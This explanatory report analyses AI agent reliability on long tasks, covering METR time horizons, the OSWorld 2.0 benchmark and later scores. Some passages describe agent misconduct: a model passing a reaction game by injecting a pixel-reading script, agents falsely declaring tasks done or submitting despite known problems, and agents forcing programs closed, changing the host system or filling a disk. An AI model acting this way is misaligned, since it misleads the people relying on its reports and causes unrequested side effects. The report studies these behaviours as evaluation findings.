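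Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, usually because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, since an agent may repeat itself because it doesn't know what else to try.

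Agents often avoid slips by having a program do the repetitive part. If an agent types 100 table rows and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole table is correct about 90% of the time. If it can write a working script 98% of the time, the script is the better choice, although a wrong script may spoil every row.

### The same steps inside a longer task

The formula *p<sup>n</sup>* assumes that a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tests this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. It compares success on a 24-step chain with success on the same 24 steps at the start of a 48-step chain.

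Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer task. The difference is 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 20). For gpt-oss-20b, another open model, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 points.

Much of the drop came from the longer input. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B had to calculate only 24 values, but the lists of numbers in the prompt were long enough for 48. The longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, longer lists explained about half of the drop, and much of the rest appeared when the model also had to calculate more values.

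The second half of the 48-step chain was harder for Qwen3-8B than the first. If the second half had been no harder than the first for each problem, the model's success rate on all 48 steps should have been at least the square of its success rate on the first 24, but it was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

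That suggests dividing long work into parts and checking each result before starting the next part. But the test used a correct intermediate value, which an agent filing an expense claim wouldn't automatically have. If the agent passes on a wrong total, the fresh start only hides the error. The tasks were also pure arithmetic, so the size of the effect for computer-use agents is unknown.

### METR's time horizon

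Counting steps makes it hard to compare agents that work in different ways, because one may write a script where another clicks a hundred times. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it expects an AI agent to succeed half the time.

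METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to its success rates:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as *t* increases. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not a measure of how long the agent works.

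The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Published estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The figures come from different versions of METR's task suite, so small differences between them mean little. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

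METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon of the best models now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original 2025 estimate.

### Does each agent have a half-life?

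Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially:

P(success) = 0.5<sup>*t* / *h*</sup>

This is the *p<sup>n</sup>* model with human minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Ord assumes a constant hazard rate, the term in survival analysis for the chance of failing in the next moment.

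Under the model, an agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

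Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. People seemed to follow a different pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks. Their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing mistakes. Mixing the results of more and less able people would also produce a slower decline.

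Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes his 2026 conclusion that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Other fits to the data also suggested a falling hazard rate.

But a curve that combines many tasks can't show this, for a reason Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would fall from 55% at one hour to 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The agent's risk of failure never changes within any task. It only appears to become more reliable as it goes, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones.

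METR's results suggest that tasks of similar length differ widely in how reliably an agent completes them. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at fewer than 2% of the tasks.

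Random slips should make an agent fail some attempts at a task but not others. When an agent fails a task every time, the more likely causes are a missing skill, a plan that is wrong in the same way each time, or a faulty task. Fixing occasional slips would therefore help mainly with tasks that produce mixed results.

Zhao used the agreement between repeated runs to estimate how an agent's risk of error changes during METR's tasks, and found no evidence that it falls. For some leading models, it seemed to rise. However, this interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one, and Zhao's arithmetic experiments show that this can be false. It is still unknown whether the risk rises or falls during real work. Finding out would require recording whether each run is still correct at fixed points.

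### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An agent can therefore extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

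The human times are uncertain too, particularly for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

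METR's participants are skilled but new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows it. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fall substantially when a person judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. He finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The benchmark horizons are estimated from models' general scores rather than measured directly by METR, and the companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's. The ratios therefore don't reliably show how much METR overstates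 any particular model's horizon, but they are a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any office job.

### Software tasks and computer use

METR has found similar exponential growth in agents' time horizons on other kinds of work, though the horizons started at very different lengths. In its July 2025 comparison, horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, which involve operating desktop programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. Many agents then still had trouble with clicking, so this gap doesn't show that they were worse at planning office work than at planning programming.

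Part of the difference may come from how many actions an agent needs for each minute of human work. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes, and an agent gets 99% of its actions right. The agent succeeds 74% of the time if the task takes 30 clicks and keystrokes, but 97% of the time if it can do the same work with three commands. Its reliability per action is the same in both cases, but its horizon in human time is much shorter when it uses clicks and keystrokes.

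OSWorld can no longer measure the gap. Its median task takes a person about 112 seconds, and Claude Fable 5 completes 86.0% of the tasks. If every task took that long, Ord's formula would give a half-life of about nine minutes. But if 10% of the tasks are faulty and impossible to pass, the model completes about 96% of the sound ones, and the half-life becomes 28 minutes. A reliable estimate needs tasks long enough to make agents fail often, such as the office jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*.

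## Keeping track of a task over hundreds of steps

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls on each. In a run that long, an agent has to use facts it read hundreds of steps earlier and notice when a new message makes one of them outdated. If it can't, it has lost track of the task state, and the result can be wrong even if every click did what the agent intended.

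### Tasks that change while the agent works

A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. They ruled out tasks that are long only because they repeat one operation or join unrelated jobs. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks (64.8%) require at least two applications or web services. XLANG Lab hosts 31 websites itself, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so every agent starts with the same inbox and account history.

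In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive during the run and change what the agent should do. In others, information is missing or contradictory, and the agent can ask a simulated user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays this user and answers only from facts prepared for the task. People reviewed its answers in 20 tasks and judged all of them reasonable.

The roughly 27 checks per task test only the computer's final state. Programs carry out most of them, and language models decide 11.5% of the total score. In a September talk about *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, said that important checks carry more weight and that later checks don't depend on earlier ones. An agent that gets the start of a task wrong can still earn credit for the end, so a partial score of 50% doesn't mean that it got halfway through.

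### First results and the effect of length

Agents worked from screenshots and had at most 500 steps. Some could send several actions in one step, which saves time and screenshots.

| Model | Actions per step | Strict completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
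| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |

Opus 4.8's two figures imply that it averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. It usually left a job partly done.

GPT-5.5 completes 13% of *OSWorld 2.0* tasks whether the limit is 150, 300 or 500 steps, according to a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completed 4.6%, 13% and 13.9% at the same limits. Its partial score kept rising, from 20.3% to 39.8% to 49.1%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps therefore brought Opus 4.7 closer to finishing many tasks but let it finish only about one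 more.

Strict completion also fell as tasks got longer:

| Time a person needs | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
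| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and one of the 38 longer ones, so the drop is real. The zeros in the last row are imprecise because a model with a true success rate as high as about 18% could plausibly fail all 17 tasks, though the failure of all four models is stronger evidence that the tasks are hard for them. The task times are also rough, because two annotators each picked a range such as "2–5 hours" and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

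The decline up to 137 minutes is surprisingly gradual. If GPT-5.5 had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, and all its tasks in the first row took the full 45 minutes, it should have completed at most about 6% of tasks that take 90 minutes or more. It completed 16.7% of those in the third row. The groups are small, so this is only suggestive, but many of the short tasks it failed were probably hard for some reason other than length.

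### Ten phenomena and three labels

To show what makes its tasks hard, *OSWorld 2.0* tags each one with the "challenge phenomena" it contains. The last two columns show the partial scores on tasks with each tag.

| Phenomenon | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Reconcile facts from several places | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Locate, place or align things exactly | 43.9% | 51.2% |
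| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Find facts the instruction doesn't give, such as an employee number in an old report | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep many rows, records or events correct | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which of two contradictory sources counts | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 44.0% | 47.0% |
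| Tutorial following | 22 | Learn a procedure from a guide, a video or earlier work | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Revise the plan when a message changes the task | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that keeps moving | 36.1% | 57.8% |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice that something is missing or invalid, and ask | 52.0% | 43.1% |

These scores are weak evidence of what caused a failure. The average task has 2.7 tags, so one failure lowers several scores. An agent may also fail before it reaches the tagged difficulty, or find a way around it. GPT-5.5 got a passing score in a browser game meant to test fast reactions by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. That success counts towards its 57.8% for streaming interaction, although the model never had to react to a moving screen.

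The researchers therefore read the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each run a label for every phenomenon in the task:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
- **Blocked:** it reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** it never got there, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut.

The browser game counts as Untested. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed too little money and asked for a new one. The researchers labelled this Handled, although the run lost some credit because of a problem in the scoring program. A Blocked label doesn't mean the agent would otherwise have completed the task.

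XLANG Lab concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state, and says that they score lowest on four phenomena: implicit-state inference, multi-item tracking, conflict disambiguation and dynamic environments. The raw scores don't show this for the two leading models. Opus 4.7 scored between 45.1% and 52.5% on those four, close to its overall 49.1%, and did worse on streaming interaction, tutorials, visual precision and media editing. GPT-5.5's lowest scores were for tutorials and proactive interaction. Evidence that hidden state is the main weakness therefore has to come from the labels and from individual runs.

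### A purchase order whose rules change

In one task, the agent is an accountant who has to fill in a month's purchase orders. Staff requests are already in the workbook. The manager has posted the budget limits, permitted vendors and date rules in a chat channel, and has answered questions about particular requests in direct messages. The run then develops like this:

1. The agent reads the channel and learns, among other things, that hardware may cost at most $1,000.
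2. While it reads a colleague's message, a notification from the finance channel appears in the corner of the screen.
3. Another message withdraws an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team and grants an exception.
4. Later, the manager corrects two errors. The hardware limit is now $2,000, and the approved hardware vendor is CenTech Solutions.
5. The agent has to go back over the rows it has already decided and change the ones that the new rules affect.

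After the rules change, a $1,500 computer that the agent rightly rejected in the first half-hour might belong on the form. An agent that never rechecks its earlier decisions will submit a form that follows the original rules instead of the current ones.

Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it also missed the approval and changed a row it was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML and overwrote the same row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Better memory for the manager's messages wouldn't have prevented this last error, which concerns how the agent changed the file.

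### From step 9 to step 492

The travel expense claim shows how long an agent has to remember a fact. In one recorded 493-step run, the agent read the account codes at step 9 and opened the hotel receipts at steps 97 and 102. One receipt listed four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and only the total, $2,353.99, would match the bank charge. The agent found the employee number in an old report at step 139, checked the bank charges at step 249 and began filling in the form at step 290, which was 281 steps after it read the codes.

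The agent submitted the claim at step 492 and scored 76%. It had used the wrong location for the daily allowance, and some images were missing from the attachments.

The researchers attribute errors like these to the way agents store information. Agents often keep early facts only in their compressed reasoning, and an exact amount or a naming rule can be lost before the agent needs it. Yuan said in her talk that agents commonly pass a difficult check and fail a simple one because, by step 300, they have lost a number they read near the start.

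Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but a wrong entry in the final form can arise in at least four ways, and each would call for a different test:

| What happened to the fact | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never took it in | It ignores the notification about the camera | Put the message directly in the agent's input |
| It took the fact in and lost it | It read the location rule for the daily allowance, but the rule is gone when it fills in the form | Repeat the rule just before it fills in the form |
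| It kept an old version | It still uses the $1,000 limit | Ask for the current limit before it submits |
| It had the right version and didn't apply it | It knows the limit is $2,000 but leaves the rejected rows as they are | Tell it to check every row against the limit |

XLANG Lab based its failure analysis on reading runs, without interventions of this kind, so the evidence that agents ended up with the wrong task state is stronger than the evidence for why they did.

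### Guessing, stopping early and leaving errors in place

The visa application tests whether an agent will ask the user for a new document when the existing one is inadequate. The programme costs $18,000, but the applicant's certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application anyway. In one of the better runs, the agent completed all nine questionnaires, stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate at step 283. The user supplied one, but the agent noticed that it was in a hidden folder and had the same account number, period and deposit date as the old one, so it asked again.

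Only six tasks test this kind of judgement, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed one. Opus 4.7's higher partial score on them (52.0% against 43.1%) is therefore weak evidence that it asks more readily.

**Missing final checks** affected far more runs. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour of four models in every task, and people verified the labels. By these labels, Opus 4.7 stopped early or wrongly declared the task done in 86 of 108 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Some agents noticed a problem and submitted anyway.

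Recovering from and repairing errors took less than 7% of any model's effort, and about 5% of Opus 4.7's. In an average run of 318 calls, 5% is about 16 calls. If each repair takes ten calls, that is enough for one or two repairs, while a 99% accurate agent would need about three. The shortfall is therefore smaller than the low percentage makes it seem, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether agents missed their errors or noticed them and carried on.

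The labels also show that in 98 of its 108 runs, Opus 4.7 at some point repeated checks, retries or resets without learning enough to get further.

### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ

The two models had almost the same partial score but worked in very different ways. Each count in the table is out of 108 runs. Apart from the first row, a run can appear in several rows.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
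|---|---|---|
| Worked mainly through code, files or APIs | 77 | 15 |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 22 | 50 |
| Repeated recovery attempts without progress | 61 | 98 |
| Drifted from the plan or the goal | 52 | 58 |
| Stopped early or wrongly declared the task done | 90 | 86 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1 | 26 |
| Possible fault in the environment or the scoring | 46 | 43 |

GPT-5.5 tends to change the underlying file directly, which is fast but can produce something that looks right and has the wrong structure. In a task with a video tutorial on the Morph effect in a presentation program, GPT-5.5 recognised the effect but inserted pictures of the finished frames instead of the editable objects the task required.

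Opus 4.7 more often used the program's on-screen interface, or combined it with code. On the same presentation, it spent a long time searching and editing manually and also ended up with approximate pictures. It typically fails by working for a long time without quite producing the required result.

Part of the contrast comes from the test conditions. GPT-5.5 could send several actions per step, whereas Opus 4.7 was apparently limited to one, since its results in this comparison match those of its one-action runs. That limit would make it more likely to run out of steps. Allowing it several actions per step raised its strict completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score hardly changed. The profiles are also based on only one run per task.

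Although Opus 4.7 tended to work through the screen, it bypassed the visible interface in 45 tasks, compared with 27 for GPT-5.5, mostly by changing the system it was running on. Both models sometimes forced programs to close. In another task, an agent saw that 398 MB of disk space remained and downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. Such behaviour doesn't necessarily lower a score, because separate safety checks record its side effects.

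About 40% of each model's runs were annotated as having a possible mismatch between what the agent had done and what the environment or scoring program recorded (last row of the table), so all these results should be read with caution. The mismatches are not certain, because the category also covers expired sessions and unavailable files, and these runs may have failed for other reasons too. But some of the June failures were probably due to faults in the test.

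### Tasks that are easy for people

Length is not the only thing that makes these tasks hard, since agents also do badly on many short ones. The researchers called a task easy for people if it takes them under 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models had an average partial score above 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average score below 30%.

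This finding is weaker than it sounds. The published percentages fit a split of nine tasks that are easy for people, 61 that are medium and 38 that are hard, so 11.1% is one of the nine easy tasks. The bar for agents was also very high, at an average score of 70% across five models. Two of those models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, averaged about 22% over the whole benchmark. If both scored 22% on a task, the five-model average would stay below 70% even if the other three scored 100%.

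The results by task length are better evidence for the same point. GPT-5.5 failed 19 of the 25 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 failed 20. Some short tasks require actions that agents working from screenshots do badly, however good their memory and planning are. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but by the time an agent has taken a screenshot, located the close button and clicked, the button has moved.

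Task length, or something that comes with it, still affects how hard tasks are for agents. The share of hard tasks rose from 44.4% among those under 30 minutes to 57.4% among medium-length ones and 76.3% among those over two hours. But a long task can be hard for reasons unrelated to memory. In a 202-step run, an agent had to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. It produced a recognisable bracket with the wrong cylinder diameter and scored 35%. The drawing was available throughout, so the agent could have looked up the dimensions again, but it had trouble turning them into exact geometry.

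### Scores since June

Scores have risen a great deal since the first results, but they come from several versions of the test:

| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, official settings |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, a second entry at maximum effort |
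| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's own harness |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August release, offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 79.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 83.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set |
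| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given | 87.2% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set |

The OSWorld 2.1 scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Steel.dev documents the settings behind most of the others.

XLANG Lab says that results are comparable only within one release, because corrected tasks, websites and scoring code can change scores. The August release changed both tasks and grading. Companies also ran the tests differently. OpenAI used only the offline subset, and Anthropic used Opus 4.8 for the model-based grading, whereas the June results used Sonnet 4.6. Safety filters can also lower scores, and they caused Fable 5.1 to score zero on some tasks.

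The effect of test conditions can be roughly estimated from models tested under more than one set of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had a partial score of about 63% in two runs of the whole benchmark and 65.7% on the August offline subset. Fable 5.1 scored 5.6 points higher on OSWorld 2.1 than in the August results, and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher, though neither model had changed. On OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 scored 5.8 points higher than Fable 5.1. So about half of the 11.4-point difference between Fable 5.1's August score and Fable 5.2's OSWorld 2.1 score comes from the change of test.

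The two entries for Opus 5 are harder to explain, because they list the same effort and tool setting but differ by 13 points in strict completion. Neither percentage can come from a single run of all 108 tasks. The higher one fits 43 out of 97 and the lower one 33 out of 105, so they may cover different sets of tasks. Counting every missing task as a failure would narrow the gap to about nine points.

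The choice of measure can change how models rank. Epoch AI charts strict completion, while Steel.dev ranks by partial score. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.3% of tasks. Muse Spark 1.3, in Meta's own run, had a lower partial score, 66.9%, but completed more tasks, 32.0%.

A partial score of 89.3% is also consistent with a wide range of strict completion rates. Fable 5.1's figures imply that it averaged 62% on the tasks it failed in August. If Fable 5.2 averaged the same on the tasks it failed, it completed about 72% of tasks. If it averaged 80% on them, it completed about 47%.

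Newer agents are also faster. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra would take roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75.

### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al., 2026), a second benchmark of long professional jobs, appeared in the same month. Sun et al. built it to narrow the gap between benchmark success and economic impact. Its tasks come from 55 sub-industries, and agents may use commands, code and web access as well as the screen. Graphical software is listed as the main tool for only 34% of the public tasks, so the results are better evidence about long work in general than about screen control.

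The best agents fully pass just under half of the tasks. In early December, Snorkel AI listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7% on version 1.1. With 122 public tasks, about one task separates the first from the third. As on OSWorld 2.0, agents do much of the work in tasks they don't complete. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of tasks and has an average score of 77.4%.

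Here too, a new version of the benchmark raised the scores of unchanged models. On the earlier version, which had 147 tasks and is archived on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2%. On version 1.1, they scored 43.4% and 42.6%. The number of tasks passed changed little, from about 56 to 53 for Opus 5.5 and from about 50 to 52 for Astra. Most of the apparent improvement may come from dropping tasks that the agents had failed.

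### Which June failures have newer evidence

Researchers have re-examined three of the failures with different tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, make up inputs or falsely claim to have finished. That finding comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour and doesn't show how often the model still does these things in a 300-step office job.

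Newer models still lose information. In OS-Omni, whose November tests included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, agents lost facts they had copied. However, OS-Omni gives agents a short history, which makes forgetting more likely.

Agents also still fail to check their results, as Artificial Analysis found with office work in the browser. Those tasks were much shorter than the ones in OSWorld 2.0, so the failures weren't due to having to remember details for as long as in the expense claim.

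The evidence for the other findings is still from June. The Handled and Blocked labels cover Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, but not even Opus 4.8. The share of effort spent on repairs, the comparison with tasks that are easy for people and the contrast between GPT and Claude models are also based on models that their makers have since replaced several times. Agents might now miss updates and guess instead of asking much less often, or these errors might account for most of the remaining failures.

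A Stanford database provides task-by-task results for eight models on *OSWorld 2.0*. Researchers could combine such results with the human time estimates to repeat the analysis by task length, but someone would have to read the runs to produce new labels.

The overall scores can't replace that analysis. Fable 5.1's score of 41.7% corresponds to 45 tasks, and 91 of the 108 tasks in the June release take a person less than 163 minutes. If the August release has a similar mix of task lengths, Fable 5.1 could have reached its score without completing any of the longest tasks.

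## Whether the three failures have separate causes

A wrong tool call, a failed combination of skills and a rule forgotten after 200 steps look different in the log of a run, but they could have the same cause, such as a small chance of error at every step.

### What would tell them apart

Three kinds of evidence would favour separate causes. The first is a fix that improves tool use but not performance on new combinations or long tasks, or the reverse. The second is a pair of models in which one is better at tool calls and the other at long tasks. The third is a weak correlation, across a set of models, between scores on tool use and scores on long tasks.

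The rival view is that stronger models are better at everything an agent does, perhaps only because they get more steps right. Suppose agents differ in nothing but the share of steps they get right, and a single error ruins a task:

| Steps right | Tool task, 4 steps | Combined task, 12 steps | Long job, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.1% | 88.6% | 4.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 74.1% |
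| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.9% | 97.0% |

All three scores rise together, as they should if the failures share one cause. But raising per-step reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 23 points to the long job and less than half a point to the tool task, so it looks like a fix for long tasks alone. A gain on one task is therefore convincing evidence of a separate cause only if the other scores had room to improve. Finding that one agent does better on the short task and another on the long one is better evidence, because that cannot happen in this model.

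### Do scores rise and fall together?

The three failures mostly have separate causes. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68), such as maths and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for one general ability. The team ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions that reproduce most of a table of scores. A single dimension accounted for 67.1% of the variation, or 73.7% when every model used the same harness. The next one accounted for 10.1% and separated the two types of harness. None of the others reached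 6%, so no large dimension for tool use or long tasks appeared.

However, the eight models range from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any two tests would rank models that differ so much in much the same order. Eight models are also too few to reveal many dimensions, and none of the listed benchmarks tests screen control. When Shi and colleagues analysed individual tasks instead of benchmark averages, the main dimension accounted for only 32.0% of the variation. They take this as a sign of richer structure, though single tasks are also noisier than averages.

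The unusual ranking of models on BFCL, the test of single function calls, is weak evidence that calling functions is a separate ability. That ranking had a correlation of at most 0.27 with the rankings on the three benchmarks that Shi and colleagues had already picked out as most independent. But the researchers could predict a model's BFCL score from its other scores with a typical error of 2.9 points. Both results make sense if the models' BFCL scores are so close together that small random differences decide the ranking.

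Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated each model's overall strength from nine agent benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking with results on benchmarks they had left out. Their published coefficients imply that the ranking was right for 18 of 21 pairs of models on BFCL, which tests function calling, 14 of 15 on τ²-bench, and 19 of 21 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line jobs. Overall strength thus predicted function calling and longer command-line work about equally well. Each comparison covers only six or seven models, and the researchers say the results don't prove there is a single ability.

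They also found that the harness can change which model looks best. On the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between model rankings from different harnesses was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect. An apparent weakness at browsing may therefore come from the harness rather than the model.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one main dimension captured about half the variation in scores across 39 benchmarks. Another dimension, of borderline statistical significance, may reflect a second ability. Models that scored high on it did relatively well at computer use and office work (OSWorld, OSUniverse and The Agent Company) and relatively poorly at video understanding and advanced maths. Claude models scored highest on this dimension and GPT-5 lowest. *APTBench* (2025) found that general benchmarks predicted agent performance poorly, but a few models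 did well on every agent benchmark. Both results suggest that agent work is partly separate from other abilities, but neither divides agent work into tool use, composition and long tasks.

Correlations also can't show why scores move together. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one ability governs everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities and improve them all with each release. Both would produce much the same scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Cartography* that the later stages of training can move some benchmark scores in opposite directions, which fits the contingent explanation better.

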